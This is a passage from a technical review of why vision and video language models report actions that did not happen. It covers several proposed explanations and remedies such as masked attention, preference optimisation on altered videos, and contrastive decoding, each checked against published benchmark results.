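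Mixing can't be a fault in itself, though, because a model has to combine frames to understand movement. *Map the Flow* (2025) traces how video models answer questions about time. Information passes between frames in the early and middle layers, then joins the words in the question that concern time, and the result reaches the position where the model answers. The mixing explanation holds only if models also combine place and movement in a way they can't undo.

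Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SPOD*, offer some evidence that the two can still be separated late in the process. They split the language model's final internal numbers into three parts: one that follows the differences between frames, one derived from the text tokens after removing overlap with the first, and the remainder. They then enlarged the frame-difference part by 20 percent, halved the text-derived part, and let the model answer as usual.

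| EventHallusion questions | VideoLLaMA2-7B, before | After | Video-LLaVA-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video, question about a different event | 46.1% | 86.3% | 41.2% | 91.0% |
| Mixture of ordinary and rare events | 62.2% | 71.0% | 57.7% | 63.2% |

Answering "no" more often would be enough to raise the models' scores in the first row, where "no" is always correct. But the scores in the second row also rose, and answering "no" more often probably wouldn't be enough to raise those, so the models probably did improve somewhat. On a separate test of event order with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, enlarging only the frame-difference part added 2.5 points, shrinking only the text-derived part added 0.6, and doing both added 9.1.

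This intervention is the closest to action hallucination, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right. Lin and colleagues describe the text-derived part as mainly static appearance, such as objects and scene layout. But they built it from text tokens, so it could just as well contain the language model's priors about what usually happens.

### The language model fills in the verb

"Cooking" is a likely continuation of "a man at a stove is" whatever the picture shows. To test how models answer from text alone, Sethuraman and colleagues asked about the steps of a recipe while showing only black frames, and included an option to decline to answer. People always declined, but Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 9.3 percent of the time, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 15.6 percent and GPT-5-nano 56.8 percent.

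That shows that models will answer from text when there is nothing to see, but not that they ignore a clear video. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced real videos with random noise and measured how much Qwen2.5-VL-7B's predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 1.98 with neutral questions and 0.10 with questions that pushed the model towards an answer, so in the latter case the video made almost no difference.

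Wang and colleagues found something similar with photographs. They adjusted Qwen-VL's predictions by comparing them with its predictions for a distorted version of the same photograph. The adjustment changed nothing in 18,600 of 20,000 cases. They conclude that the model relies heavily on its language prior for verbs. But a distorted photograph may still show which objects are present, which could be enough to suggest the verb.

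In 2026, two teams intervened directly on this conflict, using pictures of objects in the wrong colour. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied ten models that sometimes call a blue banana yellow. In most of them, the difference between the model's internal representations of a blue and a yellow banana was about as large when it answered wrongly as when it answered correctly, so these models had encoded the blue even when they answered yellow.

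In nine models, replacing the internal numbers for the blue banana with those for a yellow one switched 60 to 84 percent of the answers to the usual colour. This confirms only that the answer depends on information from the image. Adjusting the models to favour what the image showed improved their answers by at most 3.8 points.

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) described the opposite error, in which the image has too much influence. They showed five models a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. The models gave the usual colour only 18 to 56 percent of the time, mostly because they reported the colour in the picture.

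The researchers then used the cases in which a model could correctly name both the usual colour and the colour shown. They switched off the 2.5 to 4.8 percent of attention heads that most affected the conflict. This changed 68 to 96 percent of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8 to 7.5 percent of the answers about the colour shown. A small group of heads was therefore necessary for answering from stored knowledge.

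If the same heads supply "drinking" when someone is only holding a cup, switching them off should prevent the error. Lietzow and colleagues did not test this, and their models used the heads when asked for general knowledge, not when asked to describe the picture. Their findings about colour may also not apply to actions. A single patch can show that a strawberry is blue, but when the evidence for an action is spread over several frames, an expectation can override it more easily.

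The language-prior explanation also has a problem. LLaVA-Video-7B failed to report which way a circle was moving on a plain background, even though its internal activations contained the direction. Nothing about such a scene suggests one direction over another, so a model can fail to use information even without a strong expectation of a different answer.

### Too ready to say yes

A model can rank its answers sensibly and still say yes too often. Suppose a model looks at six photographs of people with cups and has to say whether each person is drinking. These probabilities are invented:

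| Photograph | Drinking? | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.97 |
| B | Yes | 0.95 |
| C | No | 0.90 |
| D | Yes | 0.88 |
| E | No | 0.80 |
| F | No | 0.70 |

If "no" gets the remaining probability, the model answers yes all six times and is right three times. But the photographs of people drinking are mostly near the top. Average precision measures this. Going down the list, one calculates the precision at each photograph that really shows the action, then takes the average. Photographs A and B give 1/1 and 2/2, and D gives 3/4 because three of the first four are correct:

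average precision = (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3 ≈ 0.92

With a stricter rule of answering yes only when the probability is above 0.85, the model would get five of the six right. Such a model is miscalibrated because its probabilities don't match how often it is correct, but their order is still useful.

Mean average precision averages this figure over all the actions in a test. Wang and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities LLaVA-1.5 gave to "yes" on HICO, comparing only photographs that contain the relevant object. LLaVA-1.5 scored 68.4 percent. A version of CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image, scored 60.5 percent even though it had been fine-tuned on HICO. Yet LLaVA-1.5 got barely half of the yes-or-no questions right, so its probabilities contained some information for telling the actions apart that its answers didn't reflect.

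LLaVA-1.5 assigned lower probabilities to its wrong answers than to its right ones, and it was generally more confident in its "yes" answers than in its "no" answers.

It is less clear how much a better threshold would help. The measure ranks photographs for one action at a time, so it could be high even if the model gave every question about holding a higher probability than every question about washing. In that case, common verbs might need a stricter threshold than rare ones. A good ranking also doesn't prove that the model used the person's hands, because photographs of people drinking may differ from other photographs with cups in many ways. At 68.4 percent, the ranking itself still contains many mistakes.

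Miscalibration of "yes" also can't explain why models choose typical absent actions on multiple-choice questions, where no such threshold applies.

The evidence that better training data reduces the error is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on questions about actions, and its accuracy on yes-or-no questions without object names rose from 59 to 77 percent. But the correct answer to about 19 in 20 of the yes-or-no training questions was no, so the model may mostly have become more reluctant to say yes. Its F1 score stayed at about 62 percent, which is consistent with that. Its multiple-choice score without object names also rose, from 51 to 61 percent, so it probably learned something about verbs too.

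### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible. A language prior comes from training data and has more influence when the visual evidence is weak, so poor perception and a strong prior would make each other's effects worse. The same model could also be biased toward answering yes. The explanations conflict only over where the information about a particular action is lost. If the encoder never recorded that the hand stayed closed, neither mixing nor a bad threshold can have lost that information.

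The relative importance of these causes probably differs from case to case. Weak perception is a plausible explanation when a model confuses a collection with a delivery, but a poor one when it reports a skier on an empty mountain. There is good evidence that models fail to use information they have about colours and simple movements, but still little evidence that they do so with people's actions.

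Separating the explanations would require pairs of clips with the same person, object and place, where the action occurs in only one clip of each pair. A probe then can't use the setting to distinguish the clips. Researchers could probe an open video model at several stages and intervene on the clips it gets wrong.

| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Probes fail from the encoder onwards | Weak perception |
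| Probes succeed at first, and blocking attention between appearance and movement tokens corrects the answer | Mixing |
| Switching off the heads that supply the typical action corrects the answer, with the video tokens unchanged | Language prior |
| "Yes" is less probable for clips without the action, and a threshold chosen on other clips corrects most answers | Miscalibration |

Sethuraman and colleagues found that a probe could tell forward from reversed video 67.9 percent of the time at layer 9 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model, but only 51.4 percent of the time at layer 18, which is close to chance. They take this as a sign that the model's expectations override the information about direction. But their probe read only the last video token, and the information may have moved to the tokens of the question, as *Map the Flow* would suggest. Probes would have to read all the tokens to distinguish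 between these explanations.

Testing whether the training data causes the error requires training models on different data. Researchers could train two copies of a model on separate sets of clips, with the same number of clips, the same verbs and the same proportion of yes answers in each set. In the first set, actions would occur in their usual places with their usual objects. In the second, each place and object would appear equally often with and without the action. If only the copy trained on the second set stopped reporting actions that didn't happen, the cause would be the link between action and setting in the data rather than a shortage of verbs.

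## Training models to rely on the action itself

Several teams have already changed how they build or train models to reduce this error, though none made as controlled a comparison. Bae and colleagues redesigned the attention inside the language model to separate information about place from information about movement. Other teams kept the design and changed what the model learns from.

### Keeping place and movement apart

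MASH-VLM, the model Bae and colleagues built, makes its appearance tokens by dividing the frames into four consecutive groups and averaging each group patch by patch, which gives four blended pictures. It then merges every 2 × 2 block of patches into one. With the 256-patch grid used earlier, this reduces each picture to 64 patches, so the four pictures together give 256 tokens.

Only one of the three parts of the movement tokens, the averaged differences between neighbouring frames, is designed to represent change, and it helped little. Adding it to a version with no appearance tokens raised the average score on UNSCENE, the team's benchmark of empty and unusual places, from 30.3 to 31.3 percent.

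Inside the language model, a mask blocks attention between the two kinds of token. The weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to

exp(s_ij + m_ij)

where s_ij measures how well the two tokens match and m_ij is the mask. MASH-VLM sets m_ij to minus infinity when one token represents appearance and the other movement. Since exp(−∞) = 0, neither takes any information from the other. Each movement token can attend only to itself and earlier ones, which preserves their order, while appearance tokens can all attend to one another. The words of the question and answer can attend to both kinds. They come after the video tokens, which can't attend to them, so information about place and movement first meets in the words.

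The other change concerns position. The usual encoding rotates pairs of numbers in each token by an angle proportional to the token's position, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. MASH-VLM uses two numberings at once, one for half of the pairs and one for the other half. With eight frames, they would look like this:

| | Movement tokens | Appearance tokens | First word |
|---|---|---|---|
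| Usual numbering | 1 to 23 | 24 to 279 | 280 |
| Second numbering | 234 to 256 | 1 to 256 | 257 |

Bae and colleagues call the second numbering balanced because a movement token and an appearance token with the same number are equally far from any word. But the average distances differ greatly. On average, the first word is about 129 places from an appearance token in both numberings, while its distance from a movement token falls from 268 in the first numbering to 12 in the second. Some of the benefit may therefore come from favouring movement rather than from treating the two kinds of token equally.

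The team added the changes one at a time and tested each version on UNSCENE and on MVBench, a general test with 20 video tasks.

| Version | UNSCENE, average | MVBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 42.1% | 55.4% |
| Mask, usual numbering | 45.4% | 55.5% |
| Mask, second numbering | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Mask, both numberings | 57.9% | 57.6% |

The new positions account for about 12.5 of the 15.8 points gained on UNSCENE. Blocking attention in only one direction made no difference. Bae and colleagues did not test the new positions without the mask, so it is unclear whether the mask is still necessary with them.

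The average is also a poor guide to what improved, because UNSCENE's three kinds of question gave very different results.

| | MASH-VLM | VideoChat2 | ST-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, empty place | 54.9% | 30.8% | 24.8% |
| Action, unusual place | 38.4% | 42.0% | 44.4% |
| Place, unusual place | 80.3% | 51.0% | 36.3% |
| Average | 57.9% | 41.3% | 35.2% |

MASH-VLM is much better at recognizing that nobody is skiing on an empty mountain and at naming the place where something unusual is happening. But it did worse than two earlier models on questions about actions in unusual places, such as boxing in a library, where the model has to rely on the movement rather than the setting. GPT-3.5 rated MASH-VLM's and ST-LLM's descriptions of such actions equally, at 2.8 out of 5, but rated MASH-VLM's higher for empty places, at 3.5 against 2.9.

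These comparisons don't show that the mask or the new positions made the model worse at unusual actions, because the models learned from different data and Bae and colleagues report only averages for the versions without the changes. Still, there is no evidence that the method helps with these actions, which most directly test whether a model relies on the action itself.

Running the finished model with only one kind of token suggests a reason.

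| Tokens used | Action, empty place | Action, unusual place | Place, unusual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | 49.8% | 27.2% | 74.9% |
| Movement only | 31.3% | 33.1% | 62.2% |
| Both | 54.9% | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The movement tokens are more useful for unusual actions, as intended, but by themselves they also identify the place more often than any earlier model did. Two of their three parts summarize what whole frames look like, so they contain plenty of information about the place. The mask can't keep the place from influencing the answer if both kinds of token represent it.

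### More verbs in the training data

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on more verbs using 60,000 samples from Pangea, a collection that combines many sets of labelled actions under 290 verb categories. They wrote a yes-or-no question and a multiple-choice question for each sample. To keep the test fair, they left out a part of Pangea that closely resembles the HICO photographs used for testing.

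On questions that name the object, yes-or-no accuracy rose from 52.2 to 78.5 percent and multiple-choice accuracy from 57.4 to 61.7. Most of the larger yes-or-no gain could come from the model learning to answer no, since that was the correct answer to nearly all of the yes-or-no training questions.

We can check this from the published accuracy and F1 scores. Out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions that name the object, about 335 ask about an action that is present. The fine-tuned model gets 215 of the 1,000 wrong. Its F1 score of 68.1 percent implies 230 correct yes answers, since 2 × 230 / (2 × 230 + 215) ≈ 0.681. It therefore misses 105 of the present actions and wrongly says yes to 110 of the 665 absent ones. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

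| | Present actions recognized | Absent actions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Object named, before | 97% | about 70% |
| Object named, after | about 69% | about 17% |
| Object not named, before | 98% | about 61% |
| Object not named, after | about 54% | about 11% |

The model accepts far fewer absent actions, but it also misses many more real ones. On a test with equal numbers of present and absent actions, its accuracy would still rise from about 63 to 76 percent when the object is named, but only from about 69 to 72 percent when it isn't.

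When Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on HaloQuest, which contains little about verbs, yes-or-no accuracy rose to 70.6 percent while multiple-choice accuracy fell to 55.2 percent. A model can evidently improve a lot on yes-or-no questions without learning much about actions. The multiple-choice gain from Pangea is better evidence of learning, because refusing doesn't improve multiple-choice accuracy.

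The wrong actions in the Pangea questions may also have been too easy to reject. Wang and colleagues drew them from the other labels in the same source collection without choosing ones that suited the picture. A photograph of someone holding a cup could come with a question about riding a horse, and the model could reject that action by noticing that there is no horse. The test is harder because its wrong actions always suit the object. The training did not appear to harm other abilities, and scores on two general tests, MMMU and MathVista, rose by just under one point each.

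### False descriptions from the model itself

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment*, have a model produce the mistakes it is likely to make, so that it can be taught to avoid them. Their method, SANTA, starts with a video and a correct description of it. GPT-4o lists the objects and actions in the description, and SANTA adds synonyms and more general words from a dictionary, such as "move" for "stand". The video model then describes the video without using any of these words.

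At each step, the forbidden words get a probability of zero, and the model picks the most probable remaining word. If the correct description has a woman holding a cup, the model can't write "holding" and may write "drinking" instead. The false description therefore tends to contain co-occurrences the model has learned. But the names of the true objects are forbidden too, so the cup usually changes along with the verb. In a published example about surfing, the false description mentions a heap of sand. A model can often reject such a description by checking the objects alone.

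During training, the model learns to make its internal representation of the video more similar to that of the correct description than to those of false ones. For a single video, the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity to the correct description, each s⁻ is the similarity to a false one, and τ controls how much small differences count. Suppose that there is only one false description and τ is 0.1. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.7, the fraction is about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.02.

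SANTA also applies this comparison to parts of the video. A tracking program follows each object named in the correct description. A small added network combines the tracks of the objects in an action, such as a surfer and a surfboard, and training matches the result to the verb, in this case "stand". This is meant to tie the verb to what happens between the objects.

Chang and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 42,715 videos, then had it describe other videos from the same collection. The table covers the verbs in the model's descriptions of the overall content.

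| Training | Verbs not in the reference | Reference verbs covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 33.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.6% | 23.3% |
| SANTA | 64.5% | 32.6% |

The error rates are high partly because this measure counts anything other than an exact match as an error, even synonyms. When similar words get credit, the rate is 58.4 percent before training and 50.3 percent after SANTA. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same descriptions also reduced unsupported verbs, so some of the reduction probably comes from learning the wording used in this collection. But ordinary fine-tuning made the model leave out more real actions, while SANTA hardly did.

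The false descriptions did little to improve the results for actions. When Chang and colleagues added the parts of SANTA one by one, tracking objects raised the F1 score for actions from 25.5 to 28.9 percent, tracking actions raised it to 29.9, and adding the model's own false descriptions raised it only to 30.0.

On VidHal, a multiple-choice test of hallucination in video, accuracy on actions rose from 83.1 to 85.8 percent. The results show fewer unsupported verbs in general. But neither test selects videos in which the setting suggests an action that doesn't happen, so the results don't show whether SANTA would stop a model from reporting a delivery because there is a package on the step. However, accuracy without subtitles fell from 63.6 to 60.6 percent on Video-MME, a general test of video understanding. Chang and colleagues suspect this happened because they trained only on descriptions,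 with no questions.

### Preferring an answer because of the video

Preference optimisation trains a model to rate a good answer above a bad one for the same input. For a doorbell clip, the good answer might be "A person walks up to the door" and the bad one "A person delivers a package." But the model can learn to prefer cautious wording without using the video any more than before.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PaMi-VDPO*, keep the answer the same and change the video instead. They train the model to give a correct answer a higher probability with the real video than with an altered one. If y is the answer, v the real video and v′ the altered one, the loss is

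loss = −log σ(β[R(y, v) − R(y, v′)])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β controls how strongly the difference counts. R is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen copy of the original model.

At the start the two models are identical, so both values of R are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training makes the answer twice as probable with the real video and half as probable with the altered one, the difference between the R values becomes log 2 − log 0.5 = log 4. When β is 1, σ(log 4) is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. A model that ignored the video could not reduce the loss in this way, because it would give the answer the same probability with both videos.

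The choice of altered video matters greatly. A clip from an unrelated video taught the model little because the difference was too obvious. Another clip from the same long video worked best, raising scores on hallucination tests by 3.5 points, compared with only 1.0 for playing the video backwards.

An altered video can also leave the answer true. Reversing a clip changes the answer to "Is she sitting down or standing up?" but not to "What colour is her coat?" Training on the second question would then penalize a correct answer. To limit this, Ding and colleagues make two altered versions of each video and give more weight to the one that changes the model's output more:

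weight of version i = e^(d_i) / (e^(d_1) + e^(d_2))

where d_i measures how different the output is from the output for the real video. If reversing a clip changes the output by 0.1 and substituting another clip changes it by 0.5, the weights are about 0.40 and 0.60. That is a mild correction, and most of the benefit doesn't depend on it. On the hallucination test used to compare designs, equal weights gave a gain of 4.6 points, compared with 5.3 for the weighted version.

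The next table compares ways of training LLaVA-OneVision-7B, all on about 10,000 examples. The first three columns of scores are from VideoHallucer, which pairs a basic question with a misleading one. The last two are from EventHallusion, the benchmark of rare and misleading events.

| Training | Basic question | Misleading question | Both correct | Events, yes or no | Events, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
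| None | 84.1% | 60.8% | 48.5% | 61.3% | 33.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1% | 61.1% | 50.1% | 66.0% | 30.7% |
| Good and bad answers | 81.9% | 66.2% | 51.2% | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| One altered video | 75.5% | 67.9% | 51.1% | 67.2% | 32.7% |
| Two altered videos, weighted | 82.8% | 69.9% | 53.8% | 67.9% | 38.5% |

The weighted method raised accuracy on the misleading questions by 9.1 points and lowered it on the basic ones by only 1.3, so the model did more than learn to refuse. Using one altered video gave a similar gain on the misleading questions but lowered accuracy on the basic ones by 8.6 points.

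Training on good and bad answers did best on the yes-or-no questions about events but slightly lowered the score for descriptions. The weighted method raised the description score by 5.3 points. That gain is more useful for camera alerts, because a model writing an alert isn't given a question that names the event to check. In a published example, the model trained on good and bad answers described two dogs as happily playing, which Ding and colleagues think reflects the language model's learned associations with dogs.

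Ding and colleagues tested the method on EventHallusion, which includes questions about events that did not happen. But the scores combine people's actions with other events, and they don't show whether the model got better at rejecting actions suggested by an object or place. The average score on three general tests rose slightly, from 67.0 to 68.2 percent.

A related method, *VistaDPO* (2025), varies both the answers and the videos used in training. Huang, Chen and colleagues annotated 3,878 videos with correct and hallucinated answers, the relevant moments and the positions of objects. Training contrasts relevant clips with irrelevant ones, and key frames with copies in which the important region is masked. The researchers report average improvements of 26 percent for PLLaVA and 54 percent for Video-LLaVA, but these averages cover question answering and captioning as well as hallucination.

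### Videos of things that don't normally happen

Shuffling or replacing a clip gives limited control over what changes. *Taming Hallucinations* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used video-editing models to make specific changes to real videos, such as removing an object halfway through or making something move in an impossible way. Many of its questions have different correct answers for the original and the edited video. A model that answers from expectation alone gives the same answer for both videos, so it can get at most one right.

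They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 105,000 questions, roughly half about original videos and half about edited ones. They then used reinforcement learning on 20,000 pairs of videos. For each question, the model produced 16 answers, and correct answers earned a reward. Training made an answer more probable if its reward was above the average for the group, and less probable if it was below. The strength of this push is the advantage:

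advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If a share r of the answers is correct, the average absolute advantage is 2√(r(1 − r)). This is largest when half of the answers are correct, so one video in a pair can influence training more than the other. For example, if 14 of 16 answers are correct for the original video and 8 of 16 for the edited one, the averages are 0.66 and 1.00. Huang, Wen and colleagues rescale the advantages so that both averages equal their mean, 0.83. Training with rescaling scored 2.0 points higher on their own test than the same training without it.

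Their test has 600 pairs of original and edited videos, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos in a pair. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 52.8 to 76.8 percent, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.3. This is a gain of 24.0 percentage points, although the paper's abstract calls it a relative improvement of 24.0 percent. The test closely resembles the training data because the same editing process produced both, although people checked the test questions.

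On EventHallusion, a benchmark from other researchers, the score rose from 33.5 to 61.3 percent. Its scores aren't comparable between papers. LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored only 12.1 percent in this evaluation but answered 64.8 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly in the benchmark's original paper.

A separate experiment with different training data makes the gain on EventHallusion harder to interpret.

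| Training data | Both videos of a pair correct | EventHallusion |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 52.8% | 33.5% |
| Original videos only | 29.0% | 29.4% |
| Edited videos only | 13.1% | 57.5% |
| Both | 70.6% | 49.0% |

Training only on edited videos gave the highest score on EventHallusion and the lowest on the pairs. The model had probably learned to expect something abnormal in every video, which helps it answer questions about rare events and reject ordinary ones. Part of the improvement on EventHallusion could come from replacing one expectation with another. The paired test is less vulnerable to this, and its results show that the model needed to train on both kinds of video.

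The gains were smaller for larger models. On the paired test, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL rose from 51.2 to 60.8 percent and the 72-billion version from 58.9 to 69.4. Huang, Wen and colleagues were able to run only 60 and 20 steps of reinforcement learning on these models, compared with 600 on the small one, so these runs may not be a fair test of the method. On four general video tests, the small model improved by 1.2 to 5.8 points.

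Hardly any of the training data concerns absent human actions. The researchers sorted their fine-tuning questions into 16 types, one of which asks about actions that did not occur in scenes containing related things. This type has 142 of about 105,000 questions, or 0.14 percent. The four categories in their own test cover impossible physics, deformed objects or scenes, changed attributes and reversed causes, but not absent actions. Nothing is physically impossible about a person standing beside a piano without playing it, so a model trained to notice anomalies may have learned little about such a scene.

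In their work on VideoHallu, the benchmark with the watermelon that becomes whole again, Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. They trained on real and computer-generated videos that mostly concern physics. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, the trained model scored 57.7 percent on VideoHallu, 4.7 points more than Qwen2.5-VL. The model got better at noticing events that contradict common sense, but the score doesn't measure whether it can reject an ordinary action that nobody performed.

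Cost limits how quickly researchers can fill this gap with generated video. Li and colleagues note that good annotations and training large models are expensive. Producing the edited videos for *Taming Hallucinations* took about 40,000 hours of processor time. Clips of people not doing the expected action, like those in UCF101-AD, may be cheaper to find on YouTube than to generate.

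## Changing how the answer is produced

A less resource-intensive approach leaves the model unchanged and alters how it chooses words. In contrastive decoding, the model processes the input twice, once in its original form and once in a degraded form that hides the action but may still suggest it. A word that scores well on the degraded input probably gets much of its score from learned associations, so the method lowers that word's score.

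The model calculates the probability of each possible token from a score. If z is a token's score with the real input and z′ its score with the degraded one, then

adjusted score = (1 + α)z − αz′

where α sets the strength of the contrast. Here is an example with invented scores for a photograph of someone holding a cup.

| | Real photograph | Degraded photograph | Adjusted score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
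| Holding | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Drinking | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2 × 2.4 − 2.2 = 2.6 |

If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "drinking" falls from 60 to 35 percent, and the model answers "holding".

The adjustment keeps the expectation and counts the visible evidence 1 + α times. In the example, "drinking" leads by 1.4 with the degraded photograph but by only 0.4 with the real one, so the visible details count for 1.0 against it. With α = 1, the adjusted lead of "drinking" is 1.4 − 2 × 1.0 = −0.6. If both photographs give the same scores, there is no visible evidence to amplify and the answer doesn't change.

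Most versions also apply a plausibility cut-off, which discards any token whose probability with the real input is less than a fraction β of the most probable token's. Otherwise, the subtraction could promote a nonsensical word just because the degraded input makes that word even less likely.

### Versions aimed at actions

Zhang and colleagues proposed a version for video, called temporal contrastive decoding, alongside EventHallusion, their benchmark of rare and misleading events. The method makes the degraded input by taking fewer frames. A few frames of someone sitting with a coffee still show the person and the cup, but little of what the person does with it. The researchers trace the expectation that such a person is drinking partly to written text, which often describes people drinking coffee, and partly to captioned pictures. They report that the method improved open models on most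 of the benchmark's measures.

Later comparisons may not test the same method. *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as shuffling the frames and links it to the code for MHBench, a different project.

MHBench is the benchmark of opposite and unfinished actions by Kong and colleagues, and their version of contrastive decoding uses the video played backwards. A reversed video of someone opening a book shows the same book and hands, but a closing movement. They average the forward score z and the reversed score r to get the degraded score, so the formula becomes

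adjusted score = (1 + α)z − α(z + r)/2 = (1 + α/2)z − (α/2)r

They set α to 20, which gives 11z − 10r and greatly magnifies small differences. Suppose a model wrongly favours "closing" over "opening" by 0.1 on the forward video and by 0.3 on the reversed one. After the adjustment, "opening" leads by 11 × (−0.1) − 10 × (−0.3) = 1.9, which gives it a probability of about 87 percent if these are the only two options.

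| Model | Both linked questions correct | Yes-or-no accuracy | Three-way choice, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 7.5% → 10.4% | 37.1% → 45.2% | 30.8% → 33.9% |
| VideoChat2 | 31.5% → 29.2% | 59.3% → 59.7% | 34.9% → 40.9% |
| VideoChat2-Mistral | 19.4% → 36.3% | 58.3% → 65.2% | 50.1% → 65.2% |

Kong and colleagues chose α and the cut-off by trying many values on VideoChat2-Mistral, the model that gained the most. The gains for the other two models are a better guide to how much the method would help a new model.

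The results depend heavily on how the input is degraded. On the three-way choice, VideoChat2-Mistral's F1 score rose from 50.1 percent to 58.1 with shuffled frames, 54.4 with a single repeated frame, and 51.9 with added visual noise. But repeating a frame halved the share of videos with both linked questions correct, from 19.4 to 9.7 percent, even though it seems a natural way to hide movement.

Playing a video backwards can't help much when nothing is happening. A person standing beside a piano looks the same in both directions, so z and r are nearly equal and the adjusted score is close to the original. With α at 20, the method might magnify random differences between z and r. The gains on MHBench are therefore weak evidence that the method helps in cases like the doorbell, where the setting suggests an action that nobody performs.

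Newer versions mostly try to degrade the input more usefully. *SEASON* (2025) scrambles a video's changes over time while keeping its spatial content consistent, and adjusts the contrast strength for each word. *VADER* (2026), designed for long videos, compares predictions made with extra attention to the video with predictions biased towards the language prior. *MACD* (2026) uses the model's own feedback to choose which objects and frames to mask.

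Masking objects could backfire when the hallucination is an action. If the degraded version of a doorbell clip hides the package, that version no longer suggests a delivery, so the subtraction makes "delivering" more probable. Masking the visitor's hands and leaving the package in view would make more sense.

### Methods built for objects

Wang and colleagues tested three methods from object-hallucination research on their verb questions. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the photograph to make the degraded input. OPERA penalizes a model for relying too much on a few tokens that summarize the text so far, which should leave more attention for the image. Nullu compares a model's internal representations of truthful and hallucinated answers, then edits the model's weights to suppress what is typical of the hallucinated ones. None requires training. The table shows the accuracy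 of LLaVA-1.5, the small open model from 2023.

| | Yes or no, object named | Yes or no, not named | Multiple choice, object named | Multiple choice, not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 52.2% | 59.2% | 57.4% | 51.0% |
| OPERA | 42.5% | 54.5% | 57.3% | 51.1% |
| VCD | 52.4% | 57.9% | 54.3% | 48.9% |
| Nullu | 52.0% | 59.2% | 56.0% | 53.2% |

OPERA's accuracy and F1 score on questions that name the object imply that the model accepted about 86 percent of absent actions, up from about 70 percent. This fits the finding that LLaVA-1.5's attention to the image was higher when it wrongly answered yes.

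Nullu made little difference overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model's layers don't reliably separate true verbs from hallucinated ones. But Nullu could also have made little difference because the layers separate them along directions other than the ones it removed.

VCD barely changed the yes-or-no score when the question named the object, and lowered the other three scores by 1.3 to 3.1 points. Octopus, which trains a model to pick a contrastive method for each case, did even worse, scoring 46.6 percent on the multiple-choice questions that named the object.

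Even VCD's success with objects may be misleading. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested VCD with LLaVA-1.5 on two parts of POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects, in which half the correct answers are yes.

| | Accuracy | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| First part, unmodified | 87.1% | 39.2% |
| First part, with VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% |
| Second part, unmodified | 80.9% | 54.0% |
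| Second part, with VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% |

VCD made the model answer yes more often on both parts, which helped only where it had been answering yes too rarely. The noisy images made the model more likely to answer no, so subtracting their scores made it more likely to answer yes. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the question produced gains similar to contrastive decoding's.

For questions about actions, a shift toward "yes" is usually the wrong direction, because models already say yes too often. Using fewer frames instead of noise could cause the same shift. Qwen3-VL-8B denied most actions when it had only two frames per clip, so subtracting its two-frame scores could make it accept more of them.

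### Why VCD left most answers unchanged

VCD changed nothing in 18,600 of 20,000 cases with Qwen-VL. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's language prior, but the clear and noisy photographs gave different scores, which counts against that explanation.

The cut-off can produce the same result, however. Suppose the model assigns one answer a probability of 99.99 percent. The cut-off discards all the others, so the adjusted probability is 100 percent regardless of the scores from the noisy photograph, and the original and adjusted probabilities are practically identical. The model can be that certain either because the action is likely in such a setting or because the photograph shows it clearly.

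The cut-off applies to less certain answers too. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 gave "no" a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent when asked whether an image contained a cell phone. If β is 0.1, the threshold is 9.12 percent, so the cut-off discards "yes" and the contrast can no longer change the answer. When models drew answers at random according to their probabilities, the cut-off alone gave nearly all of the improvement attributed to contrastive decoding. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) sets up the same comparison for longer written answers.

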